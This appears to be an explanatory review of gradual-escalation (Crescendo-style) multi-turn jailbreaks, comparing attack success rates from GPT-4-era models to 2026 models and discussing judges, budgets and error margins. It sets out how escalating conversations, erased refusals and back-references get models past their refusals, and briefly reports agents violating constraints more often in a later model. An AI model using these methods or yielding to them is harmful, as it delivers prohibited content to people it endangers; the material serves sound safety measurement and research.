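# Gradual Escalation in Conversation: How Vulnerability Has Changed from GPT-4 to the Frontier Models of 2026

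## What gradual escalation is and how resistance to it is measured

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to refuse certain requests, such as requests for instructions for making weapons. A jailbreak is any technique that gets a model to comply anyway. Gradual escalation is a jailbreak that starts a conversation with harmless requests and moves in small steps towards one that the model would refuse if asked directly. *Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025), which describes the best-known attack of this kind, compares it to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, where people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

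Researchers documented the weakness in models of the GPT-4 era, in 2023 and 2024. It is hard to tell from published success rates whether it has shrunk since then, because the tests differ in who attacks, for how long, and who decides what counts as a success.

### Training on isolated requests

A language model first learns to predict text, and it learns to refuse mostly in later training. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good replies. People then compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they prefer. Finally, developers train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) also describes a shorter method, direct preference optimization, which trains the model directly on the chosen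 and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. For safety, a typical training example contains a harmful request, a safe reply to prefer and another reply to reject.

Such an item teaches the model how to respond to one particular request, but in a conversation the model responds to all the messages so far, including its own earlier replies.

A developer might train a school's homework assistant not to write pupils' graded essays. If a pupil asks for the essay outright, the assistant refuses. Another pupil asks for background on the topic, then an outline, then a sample opening, and continues paragraph by paragraph. A good tutor might agree to any one of these requests, and none of them looks much like the request the assistant was trained to refuse, but by the end the pupil has the essay. To refuse at the right point, the assistant would have to judge where the conversation was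 heading.

*TRACE* (Li, Li et al., 2026) formalizes this gap by defining the risk of a conversation as the expected number of unsafe replies over its T turns. It proves that a good training score on single requests does not by itself put a useful upper limit on that risk. Two models can have identical training scores even if one is never unsafe and the other is unsafe at every turn, a difference in risk of T. Small risks also add up. If the chance of a first unsafe reply is at least p at each turn, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in T turns is at least 1 − (1 − p)^T. For p = 2% and ten turns, that is at least about 18%.

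The proof concerns only what training guarantees, and results in practice can differ. Li and colleagues also derive conditions under which training on single requests does limit the risk of a whole conversation. Their method uses only single requests, and it reduced the mean success rate of seven multi-turn attacks on five open-weight models (models anyone can download) to 29%, compared with 53% for earlier methods. Some of the protection learned from single requests therefore carries over to conversations, though a 29% attack success rate is still high.

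Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied how escalating conversations affect a model's internal activity. They used a small version of Meta's Llama 3 with a defence called circuit breakers, which disrupts that activity when the model begins to produce harmful content. The defence's inventors had reported that single-turn attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. Automated escalating conversations succeeded 54.2% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognize harmful replies from the model's internal activity, and it was more than 99% accurate on single requests. They applied it to harmful replies from the end of escalating conversations. The more of the preceding conversation they included in the model's input, the less of the same reply the classifier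 marked as harmful.

That is suggestive, but the internal analysis is based on five conversations with one small model, and a classifier trained on single requests could misread long conversations for reasons unrelated to the escalation. The 3.8% and 54.2% figures also come from different tests with different goals, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### The parts of a test

A single-turn test sends one prompt and scores one reply. A multi-turn test sends several messages that build on the model's earlier replies, and gradual escalation is one kind. *TAF-MED* (2026), a test of medical conversations in which the user declares an intention to self-treat, shows how much a single-turn test can miss. Across 4,000 conversations, 26.4% of first replies contained unsafe guidance, compared with 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. Of the 2,915 conversations in which the first reply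 was safe, 61.4% turned unsafe later, and a single-turn test would have counted all of these as passes. The models' ranking on the first reply also did not fully predict which would stay safe.

The messages in a multi-turn test can come from a fixed script, which the tester writes in advance and sends unchanged to every model. They can also come from an adaptive attacker, a person or model that chooses each message in light of the target's last reply. Adaptation matters a great deal against recent models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 both ways. Fixed disguises such as encodings and stock role-play succeeded in 0.17% and 0.04% of roughly 47,000 attempts on each model. An attacker model that searched for better wording succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of 7,826 goals. (That attacker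 kept rewording a request and did not build up a conversation, so the figures are evidence about adaptation and say little about escalation.)

The attempt budget is the number of turns and retries, or the time or money, that an attacker may spend on one goal. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks under generous and tight budgets. One attack on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 56.6% of the time with up to 50 exchanges, and 31.8% of the time with at most ten and no fresh starts. Another succeeded about equally often under both budgets, at 24.1% with the generous one and 24.8% with the tight one. Because the effect of the budget depends on the attack, there is no standard correction for it.

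A test also needs a judge to decide whether each reply is harmful. The judge can be a person, but most large tests use another language model, and the choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than anything else. Zhang and colleagues took an attack that had succeeded against GPT-5 71.1% of the time according to the attack's own judge. When they required three judges to agree, the rate fell to 12.0%. Franco used a panel of five models and counted a success only if four of them agreed. The most lenient of the five classified 20.0% of the disputed replies as harmful, and the strictest classified 66.5%.

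Agreement among models does not prove accuracy either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges' accuracy often fell to near chance on output from attacked models. The audit covered four open-weight models and only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. These are the harder cases, and the judges probably do better on plain refusals.

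Finally, a test may target a model or a product. Model-level safeguards are the refusals and judgement the model learned in training. System-level safeguards are filters and monitors around the model that can block a message or a reply. In some of Russinovich and Salem's conversations with Google's Gemini, the model produced the prohibited text and a filter in the consumer service then removed it. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of safeguard stopped them, so Zhang and colleagues treat their results for proprietary models as measurements of whole systems. The most serious failure of a system is a universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably defeats the safeguards across many harmful requests in a domain.

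### The attack success rate and its margin of error

The usual summary of a test is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as having drawn out the prohibited content. Lower is safer. Since any test uses a sample of possible attempts, the rate comes with a margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard approximation. For a rate p measured on n independent attempts, the 95% interval extends on each side by

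1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose an attacker succeeds in 80 of 400 attempts. The success rate p is 0.20, p(1 − p) is 0.16, and dividing by 400 gives 0.0004. The square root of that is 0.02, and 1.96 times 0.02 is about 0.039. The estimated rate is 20%, plus or minus 3.9 percentage points, or roughly 16% to 24%.

The margin of error is wider when comparing two models, because both rates are uncertain. If a second model scores 25% on 400 attempts of its own, the margin on the difference is about 5.8 points, so the five-point gap could be due to chance. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference question by question. This usually narrows the margin, since the same questions tend to be hard for different models.

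The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but in jailbreak tests they often are not. For example, 400 attempts might consist of ten attempts at each of 40 goals. If all ten attempts at a goal always had the same outcome, the test would contain only 40 independent results, and the margin on a rate of 20% would be 12.4 points instead of 3.9. In one of Miller's examples, a reading test with several questions on each passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

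The approximation also fails on small tests. If an attacker fails in all 30 attempts, the measured success rate is 0% and the formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if the model were certainly invulnerable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues for alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which in this example runs from 0% to about 11%. When a developer reports that no attack succeeded in a small test, the true success rate may therefore still be well above zero.

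The rate also depends on whether researchers count the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals achieved in at least one of many attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a published comparison in which one method had 392 tries at each goal and the other had one. At a 1% chance of success per try, 392 tries produce at least one success 98% of the time.

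### Comparing one generation with the next

A model generation is a major release in a developer's line, and the smaller updates within it are versions. To attribute a change in the attack success rate to a new generation, a tester has to hold the rest of the test constant:

- the goals, meaning the same list of prohibited outcomes, since some are much easier to obtain than others
- the attacker, including which model writes the messages
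- the attempt budget and the rule for stopping
- the judge and the threshold for harm
- the safeguards, so that a bare model is not set against a product with filters
- the settings, such as the developer's standing instructions, the randomness of the replies, and whether the model is in reasoning mode, in which it writes out intermediate thinking before it answers.

Comparisons between models can be misleading even when the same judge scores them all. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce harmful replies exactly half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge's mistakes on the first system are mostly false alarms, while its mistakes on the second are mostly harmful replies that it misses. Two generations of models with different styles of refusal could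 easily produce this pattern. The remedy is to check the judge's ratings against people's separately for each model, which few published tests do.

Franco's study nearly meets the conditions. On the two attack methods that all three models faced, the success rate was 5.76% for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% for the newer Claude Fable 5.1. Franco kept the goals and the judging panel the same throughout, but replaced the model that wrote the attacks with a newer one before testing Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 can therefore be compared fairly, but the higher rate for Fable 5.1 may partly reflect a better attacker.

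The drawback of holding the attacker constant is that developers can train later models against a published attack. A repeated test will then show progress even if a new attack would work as well as the old one did. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported success rates near zero. These were add-on defences and specially trained models, not successive commercial releases, but the same reasoning applies. A convincing claim of progress needs a fixed test to compare models cleanly on known attacks, and also adaptive attacks, which differ from model to model but are the only way to get much idea of what a determined person could do.

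Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed 373 studies of how researchers evaluate language models and their safety, and concluded that published rates cannot be compared directly. In their view, a safety test is interpretable only if its report covers six things: what counts as prohibited, what access the attacker has, the attempt budget and stopping rule, how the judge treats partial compliance, how much the defence reduces usefulness and increases needless refusals, and the exact version and configuration of the model. If a report omits any of these, two rates with the same name can measure different quantities. They decline to compare published rates for multi-turn attacks at all, because the studies differ in goals, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules.

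They also tried to assemble a table of public evidence on ten recent models, with seven indicators for each, and had to mark 13 of the 70 entries as estimates. Only two of the ten models had a directly published figure for resistance to 100 attempts. Hosted models are also hard to compare over time, because a developer can change the weights, filters or standing instructions without changing the product's name. Tests run in March and September may therefore cover different systems. The published record is also skewed in two directions, because academics have reason to publish attacks that worked and developers have reason to publish defences that held.

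### The models in order of release

The main generations between GPT-4 and the end of 2026 are these:

- 2023: GPT-4 from OpenAI (March), Claude 2 from Anthropic and Llama 2 from Meta (both July), Gemini Pro from Google (December)
- 2024: Gemini Ultra (February), Claude 3 (March), Llama 3 (April), GPT-4o (May)
- 2025: GPT-5 (August), Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 (both November)
- 2026: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and later Claude Fable 5.1; GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI

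## Tests of gradual escalation in the GPT-4 era

Two studies from 2024 are the baseline for any claim that models have improved. In April, three Microsoft researchers published the Crescendo attack. In August, the data company Scale AI published the results of attacks by professional red teamers, who try to break models to find their weaknesses. Developers have since released successors to all the models tested.

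### Crescendo by hand

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, first ran their attack by hand, on ten tasks and seven systems. The systems were ChatGPT with GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Gemini Ultra, Claude 2, Claude 3, and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Each message after the first referred back to the model's last reply. The researchers made at most four attempts per task. When a model refused a message, they usually edited it and sent it again.

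They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations. The exception was Gemini Ultra, which never produced the recipe for an illegal drug. In two of the 69, both with Gemini Pro, a filter caught the text after the model had written it.

The tasks varied widely in severity, from instructions for weapons or drugs to a rant full of swearing or a story in which one character cuts another with a knife. The researchers also graded their own attacks. The result is good evidence that the weakness was common to all the leading developers' models, but ten tasks are too few for a precise success rate.

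Russinovich and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on 2 April 2024, but the security conference USENIX Security did not publish it until August 2025, so the results can look newer than they are. They revised the paper twice, which is why it covers Llama 3, a model Meta released later in April 2024.

### The automated attack

The researchers also built a tool, Crescendomation, in which GPT-4 writes the attacker's messages. Before each message, GPT-4 receives the target's last reply, a summary of the conversation and a score for progress so far. If the target refuses, the tool deletes the refused message from the target's history and tries a different one, up to ten times, so the target's history never contains a refusal. The researchers ran the tool ten independent times on each task, with at most ten rounds per run.

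GPT-4 also served as the judge. A second GPT-4 judge reviewed the first one's reasoning, because the first sometimes refused, on safety grounds, to mark a reply as a success even after finding that it completed the task. The researchers read the highest-scoring replies to catch any wrongly marked as successes. The share of tasks achieved at least once is therefore more reliable than the average over all runs, because most runs were judged only by GPT-4.

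The main comparison used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public list. For each method, the table gives the average success rate and, in brackets, the share of tasks on which the method succeeded at least once.

| Method | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% (98%) | 82.6% (100%) |
| PAIR, which keeps rewording a single request | 40.0% (76%) | 33.0% (80%) |
| Many-shot, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance | 37.0% (86%) | 35.4% (88%) |
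| Contextual Interaction, which plans a series of questions in advance | 35.6% (82%) | 42.4% (92%) |
| Chain of Attack, another multi-turn method | 22.0% (22%) | 24.0% (24%) |

The abstract describes these results as "29-61% higher performance on GPT-4 and 49-71% on Gemini-Pro". In percentage points, Crescendo's lead was 16.2 to 34.2 on GPT-4 and 40.2 to 58.6 on Gemini Pro. The abstract's figures result only from dividing that lead by Crescendo's own rate: on GPT-4, 16.2/56.2 is 29% and 34.2/56.2 is 61%. It would be correct to say that the earlier methods scored 29% to 61% lower than Crescendo on GPT-4. Calculated the usual way, Crescendo's 56.2% was about 41% higher than 40.0% and 155% higher than 22.0%.

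Two of the attacks compared with Crescendo were tested at a disadvantage. The many-shot attack had no publicly released code, so Russinovich and colleagues rebuilt it with substitute examples. They ran Chain of Attack only once per task, in its default configuration, which is why its two figures are identical. PAIR is a fairer comparison, and it came closest to Crescendo on GPT-4, trailing by 16.2 points.

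With only 50 tasks, the margins of error are also wide. The Wilson interval for 98% is about 90% to nearly 100%. The 56.2% average has a margin of about 4 points if all 500 runs were independent, and about 14 points if the ten runs of each task always ended the same way.

Further tests suggest that the result extends to other tasks and models. On 100 tasks from HarmBench, a broader public list, the tool succeeded against GPT-4 in 63.2% of runs and at least once on 91 of the tasks. The researchers then succeeded on the other nine by hand. On 12 of the more severe AdvBench tasks, the tool succeeded in at least 20% of runs for every task on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. Claude 3 and Llama 2 refused more often, and the tool's success rates against them were somewhat lower. Llama 2's 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions were about equally vulnerable, which surprised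 the researchers.

Some attacks succeeded without escalation. For each of 15 tasks on their own list, the researchers recorded the fewest turns in which the tool succeeded against each of five models. The minimum was one turn in 13 of the 75 pairings of task and model. Most of these involved political misinformation or other mild tasks, but a sexually explicit story took at least seven turns with GPT-4 and ten with Claude 3.

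Adapting the messages to the target model also helped. When the researchers replayed successful conversations from one model against another without changing the messages, they still succeeded on most tasks, but less often than messages written for the target. On two of the hardest tasks, they almost never succeeded. Testing with a fixed script would therefore have made the target models look safer than they were.

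### Explanations of why it worked

According to Russinovich and colleagues, the attack works because a language model tends to follow the pattern of the conversation so far, and gives particular weight to recent text and to text it wrote itself. They tested this explanation on Llama 2 70B, whose published weights let them read the probability of each possible next word.

In one test, a three-message conversation moved from the subject of swearing to a particular swear word, and then to a paragraph using it. The model had a 36.2% chance of complying with the second message alone, and a 99.99% chance after the first. Its chance of complying with the third was 17.3% without the first message and 99.9% after both. But when the third message named the word instead of referring back to the model's reply, the chance fell below 1%, even after the same conversation.

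That last figure suggests that the build-up alone was not enough, and that the final request also had to avoid the explicit wording the model had learned to refuse. This fits with safety training on isolated requests. However, the result comes from one mild example on one model, and the researchers measured compliance only by whether the reply was likely to begin with "Sure" or with "I", the usual start of a refusal.

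Bullwinkel and colleagues, including two of the Crescendo researchers, later tested whether it matters that the model wrote the earlier replies itself. They put a whole conversation into a single user message and removed the markers that identify the model's replies. The model's internal activity barely changed and the attack generally still worked, so the content of the conversation seems to matter more than who wrote it. That would weaken the comparison with the foot-in-the-door effect, which depends on a person having agreed to something earlier.

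Bullwinkel and colleagues also concluded that the model represents its final, harmful reply as benign. Husieva and Alvarez (2026) complicate this conclusion in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, which studied three attacks, including Crescendo, on three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. The models' internal activity in harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart as the conversations progressed. As a stand-in for refusal, they used the signal that separated successful attacks from failed ones, and found that it was only weakly related to the signal for harm. On this account, the information that a conversation has turned harmful is present in the model but does little to trigger a refusal.

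The two findings may be compatible. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the model's reply with a classifier trained on single requests, whereas Husieva and Alvarez examined the end of the user's message and learned what to look for from whole conversations. As Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge, their signal may also grow simply because later messages are more explicit. Neither study shows what causes a model to comply or covers a large commercial model.

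### Human red teamers against defended models

In Scale AI's study *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) examined whether defences that stop single-turn attacks also hold up in conversation. They tested four defences on 240 harmful goals from HarmBench. All four used Llama 3 8B Instruct as the base model, so they did not test GPT-4, Claude or Gemini. Llama 3 8B was the smallest model in Meta's Llama 3 release and well short of the frontier even in 2024.

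One of the defences was circuit breakers, which Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested. Cygnet, a commercial model from Gray Swan AI, uses a similar mechanism. Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave safely while its internal activity is deliberately disturbed, and DeRTa teaches a model to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful reply.

The attackers were experienced, and most had tested at least three frontier models before release. They used an ordinary chat format, with no access to the model's internals. Each had up to 30 minutes per goal, and up to three people could try the same goal independently. A success counted only if the red teamer, a second person and GPT-4o all judged the reply harmful. GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the replies that both people had judged harmful, so the success rates for human attackers are probably conservative.

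For comparison, Li, Han and colleagues ran six automated single-turn attacks on the three open defences, and took Cygnet's figures from its developers' paper.

| Defence | Best single automated attack | Any automated attack | Human red teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% (developers' figure) | 0% (developers' figure) | 70.4% |

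The study's main claim is that people exceeded 70% success against defences with single-digit rates under automated attack. This is true of Cygnet and, if the automated attacks are counted separately, of latent adversarial training. The exceptions are circuit breakers, against which people succeeded only 51.7% of the time, and DeRTa, which was already weak against automated attacks. Automated results also poorly predicted which defence was stronger against people. Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than circuit breakers did, but people broke it more often.

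Scale AI released 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 prompts, or about five per conversation. These figures cannot be used to calculate a success rate because they cover only the published dataset. The percentages in the table imply about 685 successes, but the researchers withheld many conversations on sensitive subjects such as biology and cybersecurity.

Only part of this is evidence about gradual escalation. The red teamers sorted their successful attacks into seven tactics, and only one matches gradual escalation, a series of harmless-looking turns that add up to a harmful request. The others include disguising the request, placing it in a fictional scenario and asking directly. About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn, but an attack that took several turns need not have escalated.

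The comparison also cannot separate the effect of automation from the effect of conversation, because the automated attacks were limited to one turn. Li, Han and colleagues warn against treating it as one-to-one. They left out Crescendo's automated version because its code was not yet available. Bullwinkel and colleagues later partly filled this gap by measuring a 54.2% success rate for automated escalation against circuit breakers, close to the 51.7% that people achieved. The goals and judges differed, but the similarity suggests that conversation accounts for much of the difference between the human and automated attacks, and human ingenuity for less of it. The same automated attack succeeded 64.2% of the time on Llama 3 8B without the defence, so circuit breakers lowered the rate by ten points, which is about the margin of error for a test of that size.

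### The 2024 results as a baseline

The two studies show that, in 2024, a patient person using ordinary language could get every major developer's models to produce content they were supposed to refuse. They also show that the best training-based defences against single-turn attacks gave much less protection in multi-turn conversations, at least on a small model.

These tests measured systems before their developers had much chance to respond. Russinovich and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack, called Crescendo, three months before publication. Microsoft reported in a blog post that it had updated its Copilot assistants and added a filter that reads the whole conversation instead of only the latest message. It said that giving existing detectors the whole conversation "significantly reduced the efficacy of Crescendo", but published no figures. More than a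 year later, Russinovich and Salem still knew of no defence against multi-turn attacks other than filters on the model's output.

The 2024 rates are harder to use as measurements because the attackers had generous budgets, could start over and erase refusals, and used GPT-4 to both write and judge the automated attacks. However, a lenient judge does not seem to explain Crescendo's success. When Zhang and colleagues reran it on GPT-4o, requiring three judges to agree lowered its success rate only from 74.2% to 64.8%, while a rival multi-turn attack's rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6%. With both a tight budget and three judges, Crescendo still succeeded on 67.3% of 159 HarmBench goals. That figure is a better reference point for the GPT-4 era than any in the original paper, although it comes from one list of goals and a slightly later model.

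The size of the fall in Crescendo's success rate since GPT-4 depends heavily on which earlier figure is used for comparison. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, Crescendo succeeded against GPT-5 25.2% of the time. That is 73 points below the 98% of tasks that the original tool achieved at least once on GPT-4, and 31 points below its 56.2% average. In the same test as GPT-5, with the same goals, budget and judge, Crescendo succeeded against GPT-4o 78.6% of the time, which makes the fall 53 points.

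## Fixed tests repeated on successive models in 2025 and 2026

The simplest way to compare two generations of models is to send both the same messages. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) argues that this makes comparisons fairer and easier to reproduce, because small changes in an adaptive attacker's set-up can greatly alter its success rate. Two studies have used fixed prompts on older and newer models from the same developers, but only one tested conversations.

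### Escalating scripts with and without the history

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, tested seven models on 1,500 scripted conversations, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. GPT-5 generated the topics, and the researchers inserted each one into the five-message script for its category. Both scripts open with harmless questions and end with a request for prohibited content.

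The researchers sent each model the full conversation, then sent only the last message in a fresh session. The final request, model, settings and judge were the same in both conditions, so any difference beyond chance must come from the earlier messages and the model's replies to them. For example, GPT-4o gave harmful replies to 59.4% of the final requests about illegal activities after the full conversation and to 27.4% without it, a difference of 32 percentage points.

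| Model | Illegal activities: with history | Without | Difference | Offensive content: with history | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4% | 27.4% | +32.0 | 66.0% | 73.8% | −7.8 |
| GPT-5 | 43.9% | 28.9% | +15.0 | 84.6% | 78.8% | +5.8 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 33.5% | 0.7% | +32.8 | 97.4% | 88.0% | +9.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 24.1% | 11.6% | +12.5 | 68.2% | 78.8% | −10.6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 14.4% | 11.8% | +2.6 | 80.8% | 71.2% | +9.6 |
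| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.7% | 0.1% | +1.6 | 1.0% | 0.6% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% | 1.3% | −1.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

The results on offensive content are weak evidence about gradual escalation, because the GPT models complied with 71% to 88% of these requests when given only the last message. In this category, the judge, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, also counted any reply with quotation marks or bold text as a success, because such formatting suggested that the model had written the requested article. One of the published examples of a success against GPT-5 is an essay that GPT-5 labeled at the start as fictional and not an endorsement.

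Kumarappan and Mujoo report that the judge agreed with people 98.0% of the time. They list six errors, which implies that people checked about 300 replies. The judge's published accuracy figures imply that about 34 of these (11%) were real successes, whereas 31% of replies counted as successes across the whole study. The check therefore seems to have included too few of the replies where a lenient judge would most distort the results.

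The results on illegal activities are more informative. History made a large difference to four of the five GPT models. The exception was GPT-5 Nano, whose difference of 2.6 points could be due to chance. Claude 3 Haiku complied 17 times in 1,000 when given the history and once without it, so the history had a very small effect on it too. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied twice when given the history and 13 times without it. Its result partly reflects a filter in Google's service, which sometimes blocked the request before the model wrote anything, and the researchers counted these blocks as refusals.

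The experiment requires a last message that makes sense on its own. In Crescendo, the last message often refers back to the model's previous reply, so it would mean nothing in a fresh session. These scripts instead end with an explicit request, the kind that safety training on isolated requests covers best. The last message also repeats the user's innocent-sounding reason for asking, so the rates without history are probably higher than they would be for a bare request. For both reasons, the differences in the table may understate how much a well-built conversation can add.

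The experiment also does not show that the gradual steps caused the result. Any friendly conversation on the same subject might have worked as well. A third condition, with four earlier messages that do not escalate, would have helped settle this.

Kumarappan and Mujoo propose a defence called "pretext stripping", in which a safety system rechecks the last message without the rest of the conversation. By their figures, if the check blocked every request that the model refuses in a fresh session, GPT-4o Mini's rate on illegal activities would fall from 33.5% to at most 0.7%, but GPT-5's could remain as high as 28.9%. The check would also miss a final message that looks harmless by itself.

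### GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the same scripts

The study includes only one model each from Anthropic and Google, so it allows a comparison between generations only for OpenAI, between the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and the August 2025 version of GPT-5. On illegal activities, the attack success rate fell from 59.4% to 43.9% when the final request followed the earlier conversation, but barely changed when the request was sent alone.

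The fall of 15.5 points is larger than chance would explain. Its margin of error is about 4.3 points if the 1,000 topics are independent, and about 13.7 points if the ten topics in each of the 100 categories always have the same outcome. However, all 1,000 conversations escalate by the same script, and a different script might produce a different trend. In Zhang and colleagues' test, where Crescendo's attacker adapted to each model, the fall from GPT-4o to GPT-5 was 53 points.

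The difference made by history can mislead when taken alone. It fell from 32.8 points for GPT-4o Mini to 12.5 for GPT-5 Mini, but less than half of that drop came from better resistance in conversation, where the rate fell from 33.5% to 24.1%. The rest came from worse resistance to the last message alone, where the rate rose from 0.7% to 11.6%.

Some of the GPT-5 models' replies that were judged harmful may have been cautious partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely can, often a partial answer without practical detail, where earlier models would have refused outright. For illegal activities, the judge was told to treat any hint of assistance as a successful attack, so it would tend to count such answers as harmful, with or without the history. The true improvement since GPT-4o could therefore be larger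 than 15.5 points. GPT-5 also ran in reasoning mode, at a low setting, and GPT-4o has no such mode, so the test cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of other changes in training.

On offensive content, GPT-5 scored worse than GPT-4o, at 84.6% against 66.0% with history, so the overall trend depends on how one combines the categories. Kumarappan and Mujoo weight them equally, which gives a slight rise from 62.7% to 64.3%. Counting each of the 1,500 conversations once gives a fall from 61.6% to 57.5%. The separate figure for illegal activities is the better guide, given the problems with the offensive-content judge.

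Resistance to the scripts depended much more on a model's developer than on its generation. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, resisted them far better than GPT-5. This may partly reflect how the researchers chose the scripts. They tried many variations and kept those that worked consistently on several unnamed models. If most of those were GPT models, the scripts would suit GPT models best.

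### Single prompts on four pairs of models

A second study compares model generations more directly, but it doesn't test conversations. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) sent the same 726 prompts to four models and later to their successors. The researchers work at Appen, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. Twenty-six red teamers wrote the prompts, half with text only and half with text and an image. People rated each reply several times on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful", producing 82,256 ratings.

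All 726 prompts were single-turn. The researchers reset each model between prompts and list the lack of conversations among the study's limitations. The results are therefore no evidence of whether models have become better or worse at resisting gradual escalation, but they do bear on the broader question of whether models become steadily safer on a fixed test from one generation to the next.

The attack success rate, as the study measured it, rose from 19% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5, and from 9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fell from 62% for Mistral's Pixtral 12B to 55% for Pixtral Large, and from 39% for Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus to 34% for Qwen Omni.

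These rates closely match the share of ratings above "not at all harmful", so a reply rated mildly harmful counts as much as one rated extremely harmful. They also group refusals with harmless answers. The table uses the published counts of ratings to separate these outcomes.

| Model | Generic refusal | Other harmless reply | Mildly harmful | Moderately to extremely harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
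| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 17.9% | 4.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.4% | 73.0% | 13.9% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12.9% | 76.5% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.4% | 79.5% | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Pixtral 12B | 2.1% | 35.5% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Pixtral Large | 0.8% | 44.3% | 11.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31.1% | 30.2% | 7.8% | 30.9% |
| Qwen Omni | 40.0% | 26.1% | 7.0% | 26.9% |

The apparent decline in safety from GPT-4o to GPT-5 comes entirely from mildly harmful replies. The share of replies rated moderately harmful or worse fell from 15.2% to 12.7%, and the share rated extremely harmful fell from 5.2% to 1.4%. Flat refusals almost disappeared. This is what one would expect from OpenAI's change in training, which *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* credits with making the remaining failures less severe. The share rated at least mildly harmful rose only on prompts with images, from 9% to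 27%. On text-only prompts, it fell slightly, from 30% to 26%.

Claude's decline is harder to explain away because the newer model had a higher rate at both thresholds and on both kinds of prompt, although it still had the lowest rates of the four successors. Ford and colleagues attribute the Claude models' good results to frequent refusals, but their published counts do not support this. GPT-4o gave far more generic refusals than Claude Sonnet 3.5, and Qwen Omni gave far more than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The raters may have counted only stock phrases as generic refusals, leaving out refusals that came with an explanation, in which case Claude could have refused more often than the table indicates.

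A more serious problem is that 17 people rated the older models and a different 12 rated the newer ones. The raters disagreed most often about whether a reply was "not at all harmful" or "mildly harmful", and the study's cutoff for a success falls between those two ratings. If the second group was slightly stricter, that could explain much of the apparent rise for GPT and Claude. Having both groups rate a shared sample of replies would have shown whether it was.

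The choice of prompts works in the opposite direction. Ford, Van Doren and Dix's report on the first four models, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), explains that red teamers could revise and resubmit a prompt when a model refused. The final prompts were therefore partly fitted to the older models, which should have made the newer ones look safer. That may account for some of the improvement in the Pixtral and Qwen pairs. The Pixtral pair is also a doubtful comparison of generations, since Mistral released both models in 2024 and they differ mainly in size.

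The study appears to have found no general improvement on single prompts and no clear general decline. Results did decline on other fixed tests. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which covers agents rather than conversations, reports that the violation rate on the same 40 scenarios rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5.

### The limits of fixed scripts

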